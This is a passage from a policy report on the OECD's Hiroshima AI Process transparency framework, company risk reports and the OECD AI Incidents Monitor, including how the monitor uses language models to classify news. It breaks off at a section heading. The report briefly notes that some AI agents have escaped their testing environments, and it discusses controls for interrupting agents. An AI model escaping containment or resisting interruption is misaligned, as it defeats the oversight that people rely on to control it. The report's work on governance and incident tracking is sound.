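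This exclusion comes from the framework's rules, since the code itself sets no geographical limit. It is hard to see what purpose the exclusion serves, because a listing is not an endorsement and the OECD doesn't check American companies' answers either. G7 governments may not want a Chinese developer's logo on a page that carries their brand. They may also doubt that anyone could verify its answers. But the rule prevents a group of important developers from answering the common questions even if they want to, which is a serious limitation for a body that hopes to be a hub.

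### What companies promise and what the secretariat checks

A company that reports has to answer every question and attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge at the time. It is supposed to report again at least every 12 months, and the OECD may ask for an extra submission in between.

The secretariat then checks that the company comes from an eligible country, has answered all the questions and has provided working links. It will not assess or verify the substance of the answers. The current disclaimer goes further and states that the OECD does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" the content before publication. The completeness check is easy to pass because "not applicable" counts as an answer to many questions.

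The rules also let the OECD ask companies for supporting information that it would not publish. This could become the most valuable part of the framework. Companies must leave confidential material out of their public reports, so a private request is the only way the OECD could learn something a developer wouldn't tell its competitors. However, the rules set no penalty for refusing, and they don't specify what the OECD would do with the information or whether governments could see it.

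Publication can also be slow. Of the reports on the list, 31 have a publication date of 2 October 2026, including 16 listed under the second quarter of the year. If those dates are right, some reports took three months or more to be published. Such a delay would matter a great deal for a warning about a new model, though it hardly matters for a description of a company's training courses.

### What a listing means and how a company can lose it

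Companies that commit to the code and complete the questionnaire appear under the "HAIP Brand", named after the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD displays their names, logos and reports on its AI website. The OECD states that listing a company does not endorse its practices or certify that it complies with the code, but customers who see the logo next to the OECD's name may miss this disclaimer.

The OECD may remove an organisation on any of four grounds:

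1. The organisation turns out not to be based in an eligible country.
2. It has not completed the questionnaire for more than a year.
3. It misses the deadline for an extra submission that the OECD has requested.
4. It has acted in a way that doesn't match its report, or has given information that was not accurate and true to the best of its knowledge.

The last ground is the only one that concerns safety. If a leaked memo showed that a developer had skipped the tests it described, the OECD could remove the developer from the page. But the secretariat does not look for such cases, so it would depend on journalists, courts or whistleblowers to find them. The rules do not specify how an outsider can complain, who decides or how the company can defend itself. Removal is also optional, as the rules provide only that the OECD "may" remove an organisation.

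There is no sign that it has ever done so. All 25 reports from the first version were still on the list on 30 November 2026. Eight of the organisations that submitted them had gone more than a year without submitting a new one: Amazon, SoftBank, Preferred Networks, ABEJA, ai21, KYP.ai, Milestone and West Lake, a small American research service. Nothing on the list marks these eight as overdue. Keeping old reports online makes sense because readers can compare them with newer ones, but the OECD could withdraw the brand without deleting the report.

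Missing the yearly deadline is the easiest breach to detect, because the OECD only has to check the date. If the OECD doesn't visibly enforce this rule, a developer has little reason to fear the much harder judgement that its conduct doesn't match its report. In any case, the penalty would be the loss of a logo on a website. A large developer would get brief bad press, while the effect might be worse for a small firm that shows the logo to customers.

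### What version 2.0 changed

The free-text format of the first version made the reports hard to compare. *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’* (Hersey, 2025) reported that the first submissions varied widely, partly because the form had little structure. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) called this flexibility "both an asset and an obstacle". Companies of every kind could take part, but some weren't sure whether to describe the whole organisation or a particular system.

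After a pilot with organisations from seven countries, the OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework in Paris on 28 May 2026. It keeps the same sections but substantially changes the questions and how companies answer them.

| | Version 1 (February 2025) | Version 2.0 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered questions | 39 | 31, most with follow-up questions |
| Answers | Nearly all free text | Tick-boxes beside free text |
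| Main audience | Developers of advanced AI | Model developers, application developers and companies that only use AI |
| Dangerous capabilities | No specific question | An option for safety thresholds on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, and a question on "unreasonable" risk |
| AI agents | No specific question | Questions on testing, controls and ways to interrupt an agent |

According to the OECD staff who analyse the reports, the tick-boxes let readers count how many organisations use a practice, while the free text shows how they use it. The boxes are less useful for judging how well a company does something. Under sensitive assets, for instance, a company can tick a box to report that it stores model weights in a secure environment with controlled access. Every serious developer will tick it, whether its defences would stop only a curious employee or also a foreign intelligence service.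 Readers could learn of that difference only from the separate text field on the main security measures, if the company describes it there.

The questions on agents are an improvement. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* asks whether an organisation looks for risks from autonomous action and from several agents interacting. It also asks whether staff can interrupt an agent mid-task or withdraw its permissions, and what limits the organisation places on an agent's actions. Organisations can answer that they have no such limits yet. The question on secure testing, which has boxes for isolated networks and restricted internet access, is also useful because some agents have escaped their testing environments.

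The new question 1A may be the most important for frontier AI. Organisations answering it describe how they set the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes "unreasonable" unless someone reduces it. This partly fills a gap in the code, which left "substantial" undefined. Each company still sets its own thresholds, and one without formal thresholds may describe its decision process instead. But if two developers publish different thresholds for the same danger, governments can at least ask them why.

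Version 2.0 also asks who has the authority to release a model, what evidence they need and which safeguards must be in place. Another question is whether national AI safety institutes take part in outside testing. These questions are better than the old ones, and the answers would help a government decide which company to contact first.

The OECD simplified reporting for smaller firms and companies that only use AI mostly by adding guidance. They fill in the same form as OpenAI, with symbols showing which questions the OECD recommends for each role. They can answer "not applicable" to many questions, and can tick a box to say that they leave a security task to their supplier. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimated that the form takes three to four hours, depending on how quickly a company can gather the information. Firms that already comply with EU law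 can reuse much of their paperwork, because most of the questions concern matters that EU rules also cover.

### Wide participation or depth at the frontier

When the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0, it said the changes extend the framework "beyond large model developers". Its deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, said wider participation would contribute to "the adoption of AI across industries, sectors and firms of all sizes". In New Delhi in February, GPAI's ministers had also named wider participation as a priority. This goal is typical of the OECD, which treats transparency partly as a way to make businesses confident enough to buy AI. That is reasonable, but it is a different aim from keeping the most dangerous models under control.

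Safety is another reason to include many companies. A developer may test an agent carefully, but a customer may then connect it to a payment system and a database that the developer has never seen, and only the customer can report on that. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September 2026 build or use agents. Paula Goldman, an executive at the software company Salesforce, argues in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that each new layer between developer and user creates gaps in accountability. Her point is sound, although Salesforce helped shape version 2.0 and sells agents to businesses, so it has an interest in a form that suits such companies.

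Another reason for wide participation is political. Most of GPAI's members have no frontier developer. If only a handful of mostly American companies could report, those governments would have little to do with the framework and perhaps little reason to support it. Wide participation means that companies from their own countries can be on the list. It also makes reporting more normal, so a large developer that doesn't report is expected to explain why.

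The case for depth starts from the code, which the G7 wrote for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems". The organisations that have reported now include OpenAI and Anthropic, but also the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. The school had already reported under version 1, so the framework was never very exclusive. But a school, unlike a frontier developer, cannot accidentally release a model that helps someone build a weapon. When the OECD calculates what share of organisations use a certain safeguard, the school counts as much as OpenAI, so readers can learn very little about frontier developers from the result.

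Staff time is limited too, and the officials who process, publish and analyse each extra report could instead be questioning five or six frontier developers about their answers. The wider invitation has also produced fewer reports than the OECD hoped. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version when the OECD (2026) launched it, but only about 20 of them had a report online six months later. Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI were among those without one. The OECD had asked for reports by 1 September for its next review, but it now plans to include those that arrive by 15 January 2027.

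Version 2.0 partly avoids the choice between broad participation and tougher reporting, because it asks frontier developers harder questions than version 1 did while also inviting everyone else. However, the OECD recommends only one of its 31 numbered questions for model developers alone, and that one is about the sources of training data. The G7 could keep the common form and add a short supplement for the few companies that train frontier models, with questions about recent test results, serious incidents and models due for release. Some of the answers would have to be confidential, and the OECD's right to request non-public information is a starting point for that.

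The main objection is that participation is voluntary, so developers might stop reporting if the questions became uncomfortable. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all reported again after the OECD added the question on unreasonable risk. This is only mild evidence that they would accept harder questions, since a company can answer that one with a general description of its policies. Their response to a request for last month's test results would be much better evidence of their willingness to report.

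## Judging the company reports: what they show and what nobody checks

Three groups of researchers studied the reports that companies and other organisations filed in 2025 and largely agree on what the reports contain. None of the groups checked whether the organisations do what they say they do, which is what a government would most want to know about a frontier developer.

### Three studies of the first round

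In September 2025, the OECD published its own analysis of 20 reports, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, which summarises by theme what the organisations said about their practices. In its press release, the OECD (2025) wrote that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust, and that many organisations were developing "increasingly sophisticated methods" for dealing with risks. But one round of reports can't show that methods are becoming more sophisticated, and the OECD relied solely on the companies' own descriptions of those methods.

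For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), researchers in Japan interviewed people who had written the reports at 11 of the 19 organisations that had filed by the end of April. Seven were Japanese companies, and the others were Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The researchers also contacted the remaining eight organisations, including Anthropic, but did not get interviews. In June they held a meeting in Tokyo, which most of the interviewees attended along with officials and academics. The interviewees spoke anonymously and for themselves, which may have made them franker. But they all worked for companies that had chosen to report, so they were poorly placed to explain why others hadn't.

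Bogen and colleagues, whose study Brookings published in January 2026, tried to fill that gap. They read 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed the framework's designers, developers and civil society groups. They found survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group, so the sample is not representative. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, donate to Brookings, and one co-author had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the study appeared. Brookings says donations did not influence the findings, and the study is the most critical of the three.

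### Who reported

The studies count different numbers of reports because they stopped counting on different dates. TELUS Digital, a Canadian IT services firm, filed the 20th report in May 2025, in time for the OECD's analysis. Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi and ABEJA filed theirs in October and November, so Bogen and colleagues had counted 24 when they stopped in late November. Infosys filed the 25th on 29 December, according to the OECD's list. In November 2026, OECD staff wrote that the September 2025 analysis covers all 25, which can't be right because five were filed after it was published. Amazon's is one of the five, so the OECD's only full study of the reports so far leaves out one of the largest American developers.

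Of the 24 organisations in the Brookings study, nine were Japanese and seven American. Canada and Germany had two each, and Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea had one each. Eighteen had at least 250 employees, three were medium-sized and three had fewer than ten. No organisation from Britain, France or Italy took part, although all three belong to the G7.

The mix of countries was different in 2026. Of the 31 reports the OECD published in October, nine came from France, seven from Japan, six from the United States and four from Canada. France held the G7 presidency that year and Japan had started the Hiroshima Process, so companies seem to report when their own government asks them to. Britain and Italy still have no reports, though Italy's presidency had ended before the framework opened. Four more organisations filed reports in November, but none of them is a frontier developer.

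IT-Online, a South African news site, reported at the launch that more than 50 companies had pledged to file reports. Only about 20 of them have done so. More than half hadn't kept their pledge after six months, even though it only meant filling in a short form. Comparing all 31 reports with the number of pledges gives a higher share, about three-fifths, but many of the companies that reported had never pledged.

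For governing frontier AI, which developers are included matters more than the total. The page counts below come from the appendix to Bogen and colleagues' study.

| Developer | Report in 2025 | Report in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, 10 pages | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes, 30 pages | Yes |
| Google | Yes, 28 pages | Probably |
| Microsoft | Yes, 60 pages | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes, 23 pages | No |
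| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | No |
| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |

It is unclear whether Google filed a 2026 report. The OECD's 2026 list has one unnamed American entry, which may be Google's, since the unnamed American entry on the 2025 list was.

Meta and Mistral almost certainly knew about the framework when they stayed away. Ema and colleagues list both among the 17 organisations that helped shape the first questionnaire. Bogen and colleagues point out that fewer than half of those 17 filed a report in the first round. A company can therefore influence the questions and then decline to answer them without penalty. For a government worried about the most capable models, the absence of Meta and xAI matters more than that of thirty small firms that pledged to report and didn't.

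### What the companies wrote

The most relevant finding in *G7 AI transparency reporting*, the OECD's summary of its analysis, is that organisations developing highly capable models have defined levels of ability at which they add safeguards. Large technology firms had more advanced ways of assessing risks to society as a whole, while smaller organisations mostly looked at the risks of particular applications. A few organisations were studying the security problems of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most tasks. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but only some of the larger firms used watermarks or similar technical labels.

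These findings show fairly well what is normal in the industry, but they don't help much with judging any one company. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and half had 17 or fewer. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. About a third relied heavily on links to other websites. Several marked whole groups of questions as not applicable, which was often reasonable. TELUS Digital, for instance, explained that it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

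Bogen and colleagues found most answers too general to verify. Organisations rarely separated what they were already doing from what they planned to do or were trying out. They described programmes for testing models but seldom gave error rates or test scores. The answers lacked detail partly because many questions on the questionnaire took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company could answer truthfully without explaining how it does X or how well.

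According to the study, developers under heavy public scrutiny have the resources to answer in detail but may "paradoxically provide less granular information" and refer readers to documents they have already published. Anthropic is the clearest example. Its report was shorter than the Korean preparatory school's, and only a tiny German consultancy filed a shorter one. Microsoft faces much the same scrutiny but wrote 60 pages. With so few frontier developers in the sample, the pattern of less detail under scrutiny is only a tendency in some companies' reports.

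A short report also doesn't mean that a company is secretive. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report disclosing that it had developed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Governments would want that information, but Anthropic released it in its own format, on its own schedule and on its own website. If every developer does this, officials have to collect the documents and work out which parts are comparable, which is work a hub should save them.

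### One question and three answers

The first questionnaire included a question about the practices an organisation uses to identify and evaluate risks throughout the life of an AI system. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) and OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) appeared nine minutes apart on 15 April 2025, so the two companies were answering at the same stage of the technology. The third answer in the table, which OECD staff quote in *Governing agentic AI*, comes from an unnamed firm with fewer than ten employees. It is less comparable because it dates from 2026 and covers only the risks of AI agents.

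| Organisation | Answer in brief | What an outsider could check | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | See three sections of the company's Transparency Hub, on risk assessments, monitoring after release, and sharing information about threats | The hub as it stands today | An answer in the report itself |
| OpenAI | Tests models before release, including for dangerous abilities in chemistry, biology, hacking and autonomous action; looks for misuse afterwards with software and human reviewers | Whether outside testers took part, by asking them | Test results, and how often OpenAI found something serious |
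| Very small firm | Examines which connectors and tools each AI tool can reach, and what it could do without a person | Very little, unless the firm shows its assessments | How many tools the firm rejected or restricted |

Readers can tell from these answers that OpenAI tests for four specific dangers, but not whether Anthropic tests for the same ones. Anthropic's hub has the relevant material, including a description of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the strength of safeguards to the size of the risk. But the company can rewrite the hub at any time, and readers of the 2025 report then can't be sure what its answer was in 2025. This affects nearly the whole document, because 36 of Anthropic's 39 answers point to the hub.

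OpenAI's answer to the next question, on testing before release, is much more concrete. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI had more than 100 outside testers try to make the model misbehave. They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. The company also names organisations that have tested its models, including the American and British AI safety institutes and two independent evaluators, METR and Apollo, so a sceptical official could check with them. However, the figures show only how much effort went into testing, not how many testers succeeded or what OpenAI changed as a result.

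The best part of OpenAI's report is probably its rule for dangerous capabilities. A model with a "High" score needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI releases it, and a model with a "Critical" score needs them before OpenAI develops it further. An outsider can hold a company to a rule like this, for example by asking for the score of a model already on sale, but OpenAI still decides what counts as sufficient.

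The small firm's answer is short but sensible, since an agent's danger depends a good deal on what it can access. OECD staff chose this excerpt as a good example, so it probably isn't typical of small firms' answers.

The two developers' answers are perfectly comparable on one question, whether they use incident reports to help identify risks. Both answered "yes", but a reader learns almost nothing from that.

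A company can answer every question about sharing incident information and still leave the main point unanswered. Anthropic referred readers to its hub and mentioned an agreement with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to share information on threats. Seven months later, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a comparison of developers' public commitments, listed no framework at Anthropic for reporting serious incidents. It did list a promise to tell the US government when a model needs stronger protection than the company's second safety level. A government that read only the OECD report would not have learned about the promise or the missing framework.

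### What the second round adds on agents

The tick-boxes in version 2.0 have already produced more useful numbers. Of the 26 organisations that build or use agents, 20 report specific ways of identifying risks from agents, and 16 describe how they account for agents when managing risks over a system's lifetime. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, meaning the model together with its tools, data, memory and connections to other software.

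The last figure matters most, because testing a model alone won't reveal the damage it could do once it is connected to other software. Fewer than a third of the organisations that build or use agents report the kind of assessment suited to agents. That finding is more informative than most of what the OECD drew from the 2025 reports.

The numbers are uncertain because some organisations may assess whole systems without mentioning it, while others may mention such assessments but do them poorly. The total of eight also does not show how many are frontier developers. The OECD could easily fix that by publishing a separate count for companies that train their own large models.

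### Reasons to think reporting changes conduct

The best evidence that reporting changes anything comes from inside the companies. Many of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed valued preparing a report because it made legal, technical and management staff agree on who was responsible for what. The OECD heard the same from participants. Several Japanese companies found this coordination difficult, which suggests that the departments hadn't been doing it before. If a company discovers while preparing its report that nobody is in charge of handling incidents, it can fix the problem even if no outsider reads the report.

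Companies can also learn from one another's reports. Some interviewees had read other companies' reports closely enough to complain that the level of detail was uneven. A small developer that has never set a threshold for dangerous capabilities can see how OpenAI words one and adapt it. Companies can learn this way even if the OECD checks nothing, although copying a policy is easier than carrying it out.

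Customers are the third possible influence. Companies that sell to other businesses told Ema and colleagues that they wrote their reports with clients in mind, because clients need the information to choose suppliers and draft contracts. A bank, for example, can ask an AI supplier why its report has no answer on stolen model weights when a competitor's does. One interviewee thought interest from shareholders and large investors would be a strong driver, but this was a hope. Neither Ema's team nor Bogen's describes a customer who changed supplier because of a report.

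All of this probably helps ordinary companies more than frontier developers. According to Anthropic's hub, the company published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, a month before the G7 agreed on its code. OpenAI's answers about severe risks rely on its own Preparedness Framework. Neither company seems to have needed the questionnaire to write its rules. At most, the questionnaire could keep those rules in public view and make it more embarrassing to drop one.

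### Reasons to think it is publicity

Companies decide whether to report, what to include and how to phrase it, and nobody checks the result. Some told Ema and colleagues that they saw the report as part of their brand strategy, aimed at shareholders, the public and students looking for jobs. Bogen and colleagues found that some smaller firms mixed real content with promotion and used the OECD's website to gain visibility. Companies can reasonably advertise their good practices, but they have little reason to mention bad ones.

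The exercise also involved little new work for some companies. Several interviewees said they had answered mainly by rearranging information that was already public. Such a report may be convenient for readers, but it can't have changed the company's conduct much.

Public pressure depends on people reading the reports, and few seem to. About half of respondents to the Brookings survey had heard of the framework but didn't know it in detail. The survey went out through channels for people who work on AI, so awareness among ordinary customers must be far lower. Bogen and colleagues conclude that unless observers can see how companies carry out what they describe, both observers and companies may come to treat the reports as a compliance chore or "public relations exercise".

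Neither account is true of every company. A telecoms operator that appoints its first AI risk committee while filling in the form has changed its practices, but the form has changed nothing at a frontier developer that pastes in links to its website.

### The quarrel over ranking

At the Tokyo meeting in June 2025, Ema and colleagues showed participants a sample ranking and criteria for evaluating the reports. Some participants objected strongly. The researchers then advised auditors, rating agencies and journalists against using simple scores. They cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it.

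Slides from the University of Tokyo (2025) record a fairly moderate version of the objection: nobody should score reports without considering differences between business models. The OECD's summary describes strong opposition to any ranking, on the grounds that it could penalise honesty and deter companies from taking part.

The worry that comparing reports will discourage honesty is justified as long as nobody verifies them. Suppose one developer admits that an outside tester got past its safeguards in an afternoon, while another writes three polished paragraphs about its commitment to security. A ranking based on the text alone could easily place the second developer higher, and the next year the first would write polished paragraphs too. This is a reason to check the reports before comparing them rather than a good argument against comparison.

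The point about business models is right for the list as a whole, since a score covering both Microsoft and a preparatory school would be meaningless. It is much weaker for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which sell similar products and test for many of the same dangers. Bogen and colleagues note that companies may also resist anything that makes reports easier to compare if it would expose their weaknesses. But a company with better safeguards than its competitors gains little from reporting if readers can't see the difference.

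Outsiders will compare developers anyway, as the Future of Life Institute already does with public documents. The OECD could leave the scoring to them and concentrate on making the facts comparable. Bogen and colleagues suggest letting readers filter reports by the type and size of company, and asking companies to answer in the form itself instead of through links. They also want each report to name any independent auditor and state which parts they reviewed, when, and what they found. Ema and colleagues would rather keep audits separate from the framework to avoid scaring off participants. That is a fair concern for small firms, because an audit could cost far more than the report, but frontier developers can afford one.

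### What evidence would settle it

Bogen and colleagues asked organisations that had reported whether the process had encouraged changes to their policies. The answers won't be enough to show that it did. Even if they all said yes, that would be another claim by companies about themselves, and from a couple of dozen organisations at most.

Comparing a company's reports over time would be better. Sixteen organisations, including Google, filed in both 2025 and 2026. If several of them adopted a safeguard after reading about it in a competitor's report, and could point to the meeting where they decided to, that would be good evidence that reports change conduct. The new format makes this comparison harder, because a practice that first appears in 2026 may be new, or the company may have had it for years and mentioned it only because the new format has a box for it.

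A company that writes its report mainly for publicity will not report that it delayed a model because of a failed test, or that it still has no way to interrupt its agents. If companies start to make such admissions and file again the following year, that would also make publicity a much less convincing explanation for why they report.

If customers use the reports, it should be easy to find tenders and contracts that require suppliers to file one. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments count a good report in a company's favour when they buy AI. This would give companies a stronger reason to take part, but also to exaggerate, so it would be unwise to do it before anyone checks the answers.

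Spot checks would be the most direct way to test the reports. The OECD's staff could pick three claims from each frontier developer's report, such as that outside experts tested a certain model before release, and use their right to request unpublished information to ask for names, dates and the testers' conclusions. Outside evaluators who already work inside some of these companies could check the more sensitive claims. If nearly all the claims held up, governments could trust the rest of the reports more. If a developer refused to answer, or its claims turned out to describe plans rather than completed work, governments would have reason to give its next report less weight. With only five or six developers to check, the work would probably take a small team a few weeks a year, though the G7 governments would have to agree to it first.

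## Recording AI incidents: definitions, news monitoring and a common form

Companies that report under the Hiroshima code describe how they would handle an incident, but they don't have to list past incidents. The OECD collects incidents separately. It has a set of definitions, a monitor that finds cases in the news, and a voluntary common form.

### What counts as an incident

OECD staff first presented a plan for common incident reporting to national officials in November 2022. They compared more than 30 standards and laws dealing with risk and harm, and the Digital Policy Committee approved the resulting definitions in March 2024. For an event, or a series of events, to count as an AI incident, an AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm, as Perset and Aranda (2024) explain in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*:

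- injury or harm to the health of a person or group, including mental health
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

If an event could plausibly have led to one of these harms, or still could, it is a hazard, so near misses are hazards.

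A serious AI incident involves a death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. A serious AI hazard could plausibly lead to any of these, or to an AI disaster. Perset and Aranda define a disaster as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources.

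The table applies the definitions to six cases. The crash is an example in the OECD's *Event Registry data*, a note on the monitor's older method. The wrongful arrest and the scam come from the OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI*. The other three cases and their classifications come from the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* as it stood on 22 October 2026.

| Event | Class | Reason |
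|---|---|---|
| A Tesla on Autopilot fails to stop at a junction, and the crash kills a 22-year-old | Serious incident | Someone died |
| A man spends ten days in jail after a faulty facial recognition match | Incident, and arguably a serious one | The mistake violated his rights |
| Criminals use deepfakes of Brad Pitt to take €830,000 from a woman | Incident | She lost money, even though the AI worked as the criminals intended |
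| Barclays announces about 5,000 job cuts, mainly because of AI | Incident, according to the monitor | Workers suffer economic harm |
| Goldman Sachs forecasts that AI could displace up to 9% of US workers | Hazard, according to the monitor | The harm is plausible but hasn't happened |
| A Chinese company shows a robot that can disarm attackers and lift cars | Hazard, according to the monitor | The robot could hurt someone if it malfunctioned |

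The line between an incident and a serious incident is deliberately loose, because each country may decide what is serious. The wording on infrastructure, which follows the EU's AI Act, is also narrow, because it covers only disruption that is both serious and irreversible. If an AI agent cut off a city's electricity for two days before engineers restored it, the disruption would be serious but not irreversible. The event would probably still qualify because of deaths or financial losses during the blackout, but two governments could easily record it at different levels. This would matter a good deal if a rule required developers to report only serious incidents.

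A bigger problem is that the hazard category has no obvious lower limit, since almost any powerful product could plausibly hurt someone. An agent that escapes its test environment without doing damage is a hazard, but so is a bank's forecast about jobs. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) makes finer distinctions, separating hazards (conditions of the system) from situations in which the system interacts with the outside world, near misses and harmful events. A government that wants a warning about frontier AI needs the near misses most, but the OECD files them together with forecasts and product launches.

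### How a news story becomes an entry

The monitor opened in 2023, with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a charity. It relies on Event Registry, a commercial service that collects news from around the world and groups articles about the same happening into an "event". The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes what has happened to these events since November 2024:

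1. The monitor retrieves events that Event Registry has tagged with AI concepts, such as machine learning, facial recognition or self-driving cars. There are about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and removes those that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The same models classify each article separately, and the majority decides. If an event looks like an incident but two of its three articles describe a hazard, it becomes a hazard.
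4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary from three articles by leading outlets. It also adds details such as the country, the type of harm and who suffered it.
5. The software compares the new summary with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor. The model then decides whether the event is new or belongs to an existing entry.

The software runs every day on events that are one to four days old. This gives newspapers time to cover a story properly, but the software is likely to treat articles that appear later as a separate event.

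Before November 2024, the monitor used an older kind of machine-learning model to check single sentences for an AI incident linking two named things, such as Tesla and Autopilot. The new models read whole summaries and articles and apply the OECD's definitions directly, which should work considerably better. The OECD is now re-sorting its older cases with the new method. Until it finishes, changes in a chart that spans November 2024 may partly reflect the change of method.

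The OECD has given different figures for the monitor's input. At the launch, it reported 150,000 news sources and more than a million stories a day. In its current methodology, it reports more than 150,000 articles a day, and in its note on the older method it gives the same number but specifies that the articles are in English. Most likely, Event Registry collects about a million stories a day in all languages, of which some 150,000 are in English. The figure of 150,000 sources may be a separate fact about Event Registry or a mix-up. The safer number to quote is 150,000 articles a day, because it appears in both technical descriptions.

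The OECD's incident monitor may miss cases that only Chinese or Portuguese newspapers covered, although it does include events in China and Brazil. In September 2026 its search page let users filter by four languages, Arabic, English, French and German, according to the OECD.

On 12 November 2026 the OECD listed about 19,011 incidents and hazards combined, up from 18,579 three weeks earlier, or about 20 new entries a day. The methodology page gives an average of 10 a day in one place and 30 in another, so neither figure seems to be current.

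### How well the monitor sorts the news

The OECD published error rates for the older method. In a test on 339 examples, 89% of the cases the model flagged were real incidents, and it found 90% of all the real incidents. These rates are high partly because 245 of the examples were real incidents, so a model that flagged everything would have been right 72% of the time. The published rates imply that the model wrongly flagged about 27 of the 94 examples that were not incidents, though the testers had chosen these to be difficult. The model was much worse at identifying the type of harm, scoring 57%.

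The methodology page gives no error rates for the new method. The OECD could easily estimate them by having a few officials classify several hundred events by hand and comparing the results. It could probably also reduce errors by replacing GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, with a newer model. Choosing one from another company would avoid using an OpenAI model to classify whether events at OpenAI count as incidents. This possible conflict of interest is unlikely to matter much for such a simple task, but a public body should avoid it if it can do so easily.

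In the meantime, the monitor's entries give some idea of its quality. In October 2026 AI systems found flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Although both classifications are defensible, the monitor listed the same flaws as an incident on 21 October, because websites went offline, and as a hazard on 22 October, because nobody had reported a break-in.

Another entry wrongly records an AI incident. Ukrainian drones damaged Russian data centres, and the monitor included the strikes because they disrupted AI services. The OECD's definition requires an AI system to lead to the harm, but in this case the strikes harmed the AI systems. The monitor also listed as a hazard a warning about AI and inequality by officials of the International Monetary Fund and the OECD, so the OECD's own public warnings can add to its list of hazards.

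Of the first 17 entries for 12 November, nine are incidents and eight are hazards. The hazards include an Israeli missile, an Indian satellite programme, a German drone company's fundraising, a speech by a governor of the US Federal Reserve, and two entries on smart glasses in South Korean exams. None of the eight is a near miss at a frontier developer. One of the incidents is a lawsuit against AI companies over cyberattacks and other past harms, so the monitor may well have counted some of them already.

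These few dozen cases out of 19,000 are not enough to calculate an error rate, but they show that the total is not a reliable count of separate events in which AI hurt someone. The OECD warns users that it "does not independently verify" the information, and it labels each summary as AI-written.

### Why more news does not mean more harm

In 2025 the monitor was adding about 330 reports a month, according to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. By the autumn of 2026 it was adding roughly 600. More people use AI, journalists write more about it, and editors now consider chatbot mistakes they once ignored newsworthy, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that AI was doing almost twice as much harm. The re-sorting of old cases may also have changed the total.

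In its overview, *AI Incidents*, the OECD refers to an "exponential increase" in incidents, while on the monitor's front page it notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true. If newspapers covered 1,000 AI events in one year, 50 of them harmful, and 3,000 the next year, 100 of them harmful, the number of harmful events covered would have doubled while their share fell from 5% to about 3%.

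The share does not measure safety either, because news of many product launches would lower it without preventing any accidents. Governments need to know the harm per use. Aviation authorities can divide accidents by flights, but the monitor has no count of how often people use AI systems, so it can only compare one kind of news with another.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) groups the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. Some themes take up a growing share, others come and go, and others decline. Using shares is a fairly sensible way to remove the general growth in AI news, but it means that one theme's share can grow only if others shrink. If stories about deepfakes triple, privacy's share may fall even though there are more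 privacy cases than before. Officials can use the study to see what the press is paying attention to and anticipate public demands, but not to tell which danger is growing fastest.

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, takes submissions from the public, and people review each one. It added 148 incidents from May to July 2026 (AI Incident Database, 2026), whereas the monitor, at its autumn pace, would add about 1,900 entries in three months. Only five of the 148 fell under economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms, a group that includes AI-assisted layoffs. Researchers counting harms at work would therefore get very different totals from the two sources, and much of the gap would come from how each one selects and merges cases.

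A trend that appeared in both the monitor and the independent database would be better evidence than a trend in only one. TIME reported in January 2026 that, in an analysis of the independent database, cases of malicious use had risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. If the monitor showed the same pattern after removing duplicates, the pattern would be less likely to result from how one of them collects incidents. But both depend heavily on what becomes public, so they could share the same errors.

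### The common reporting form

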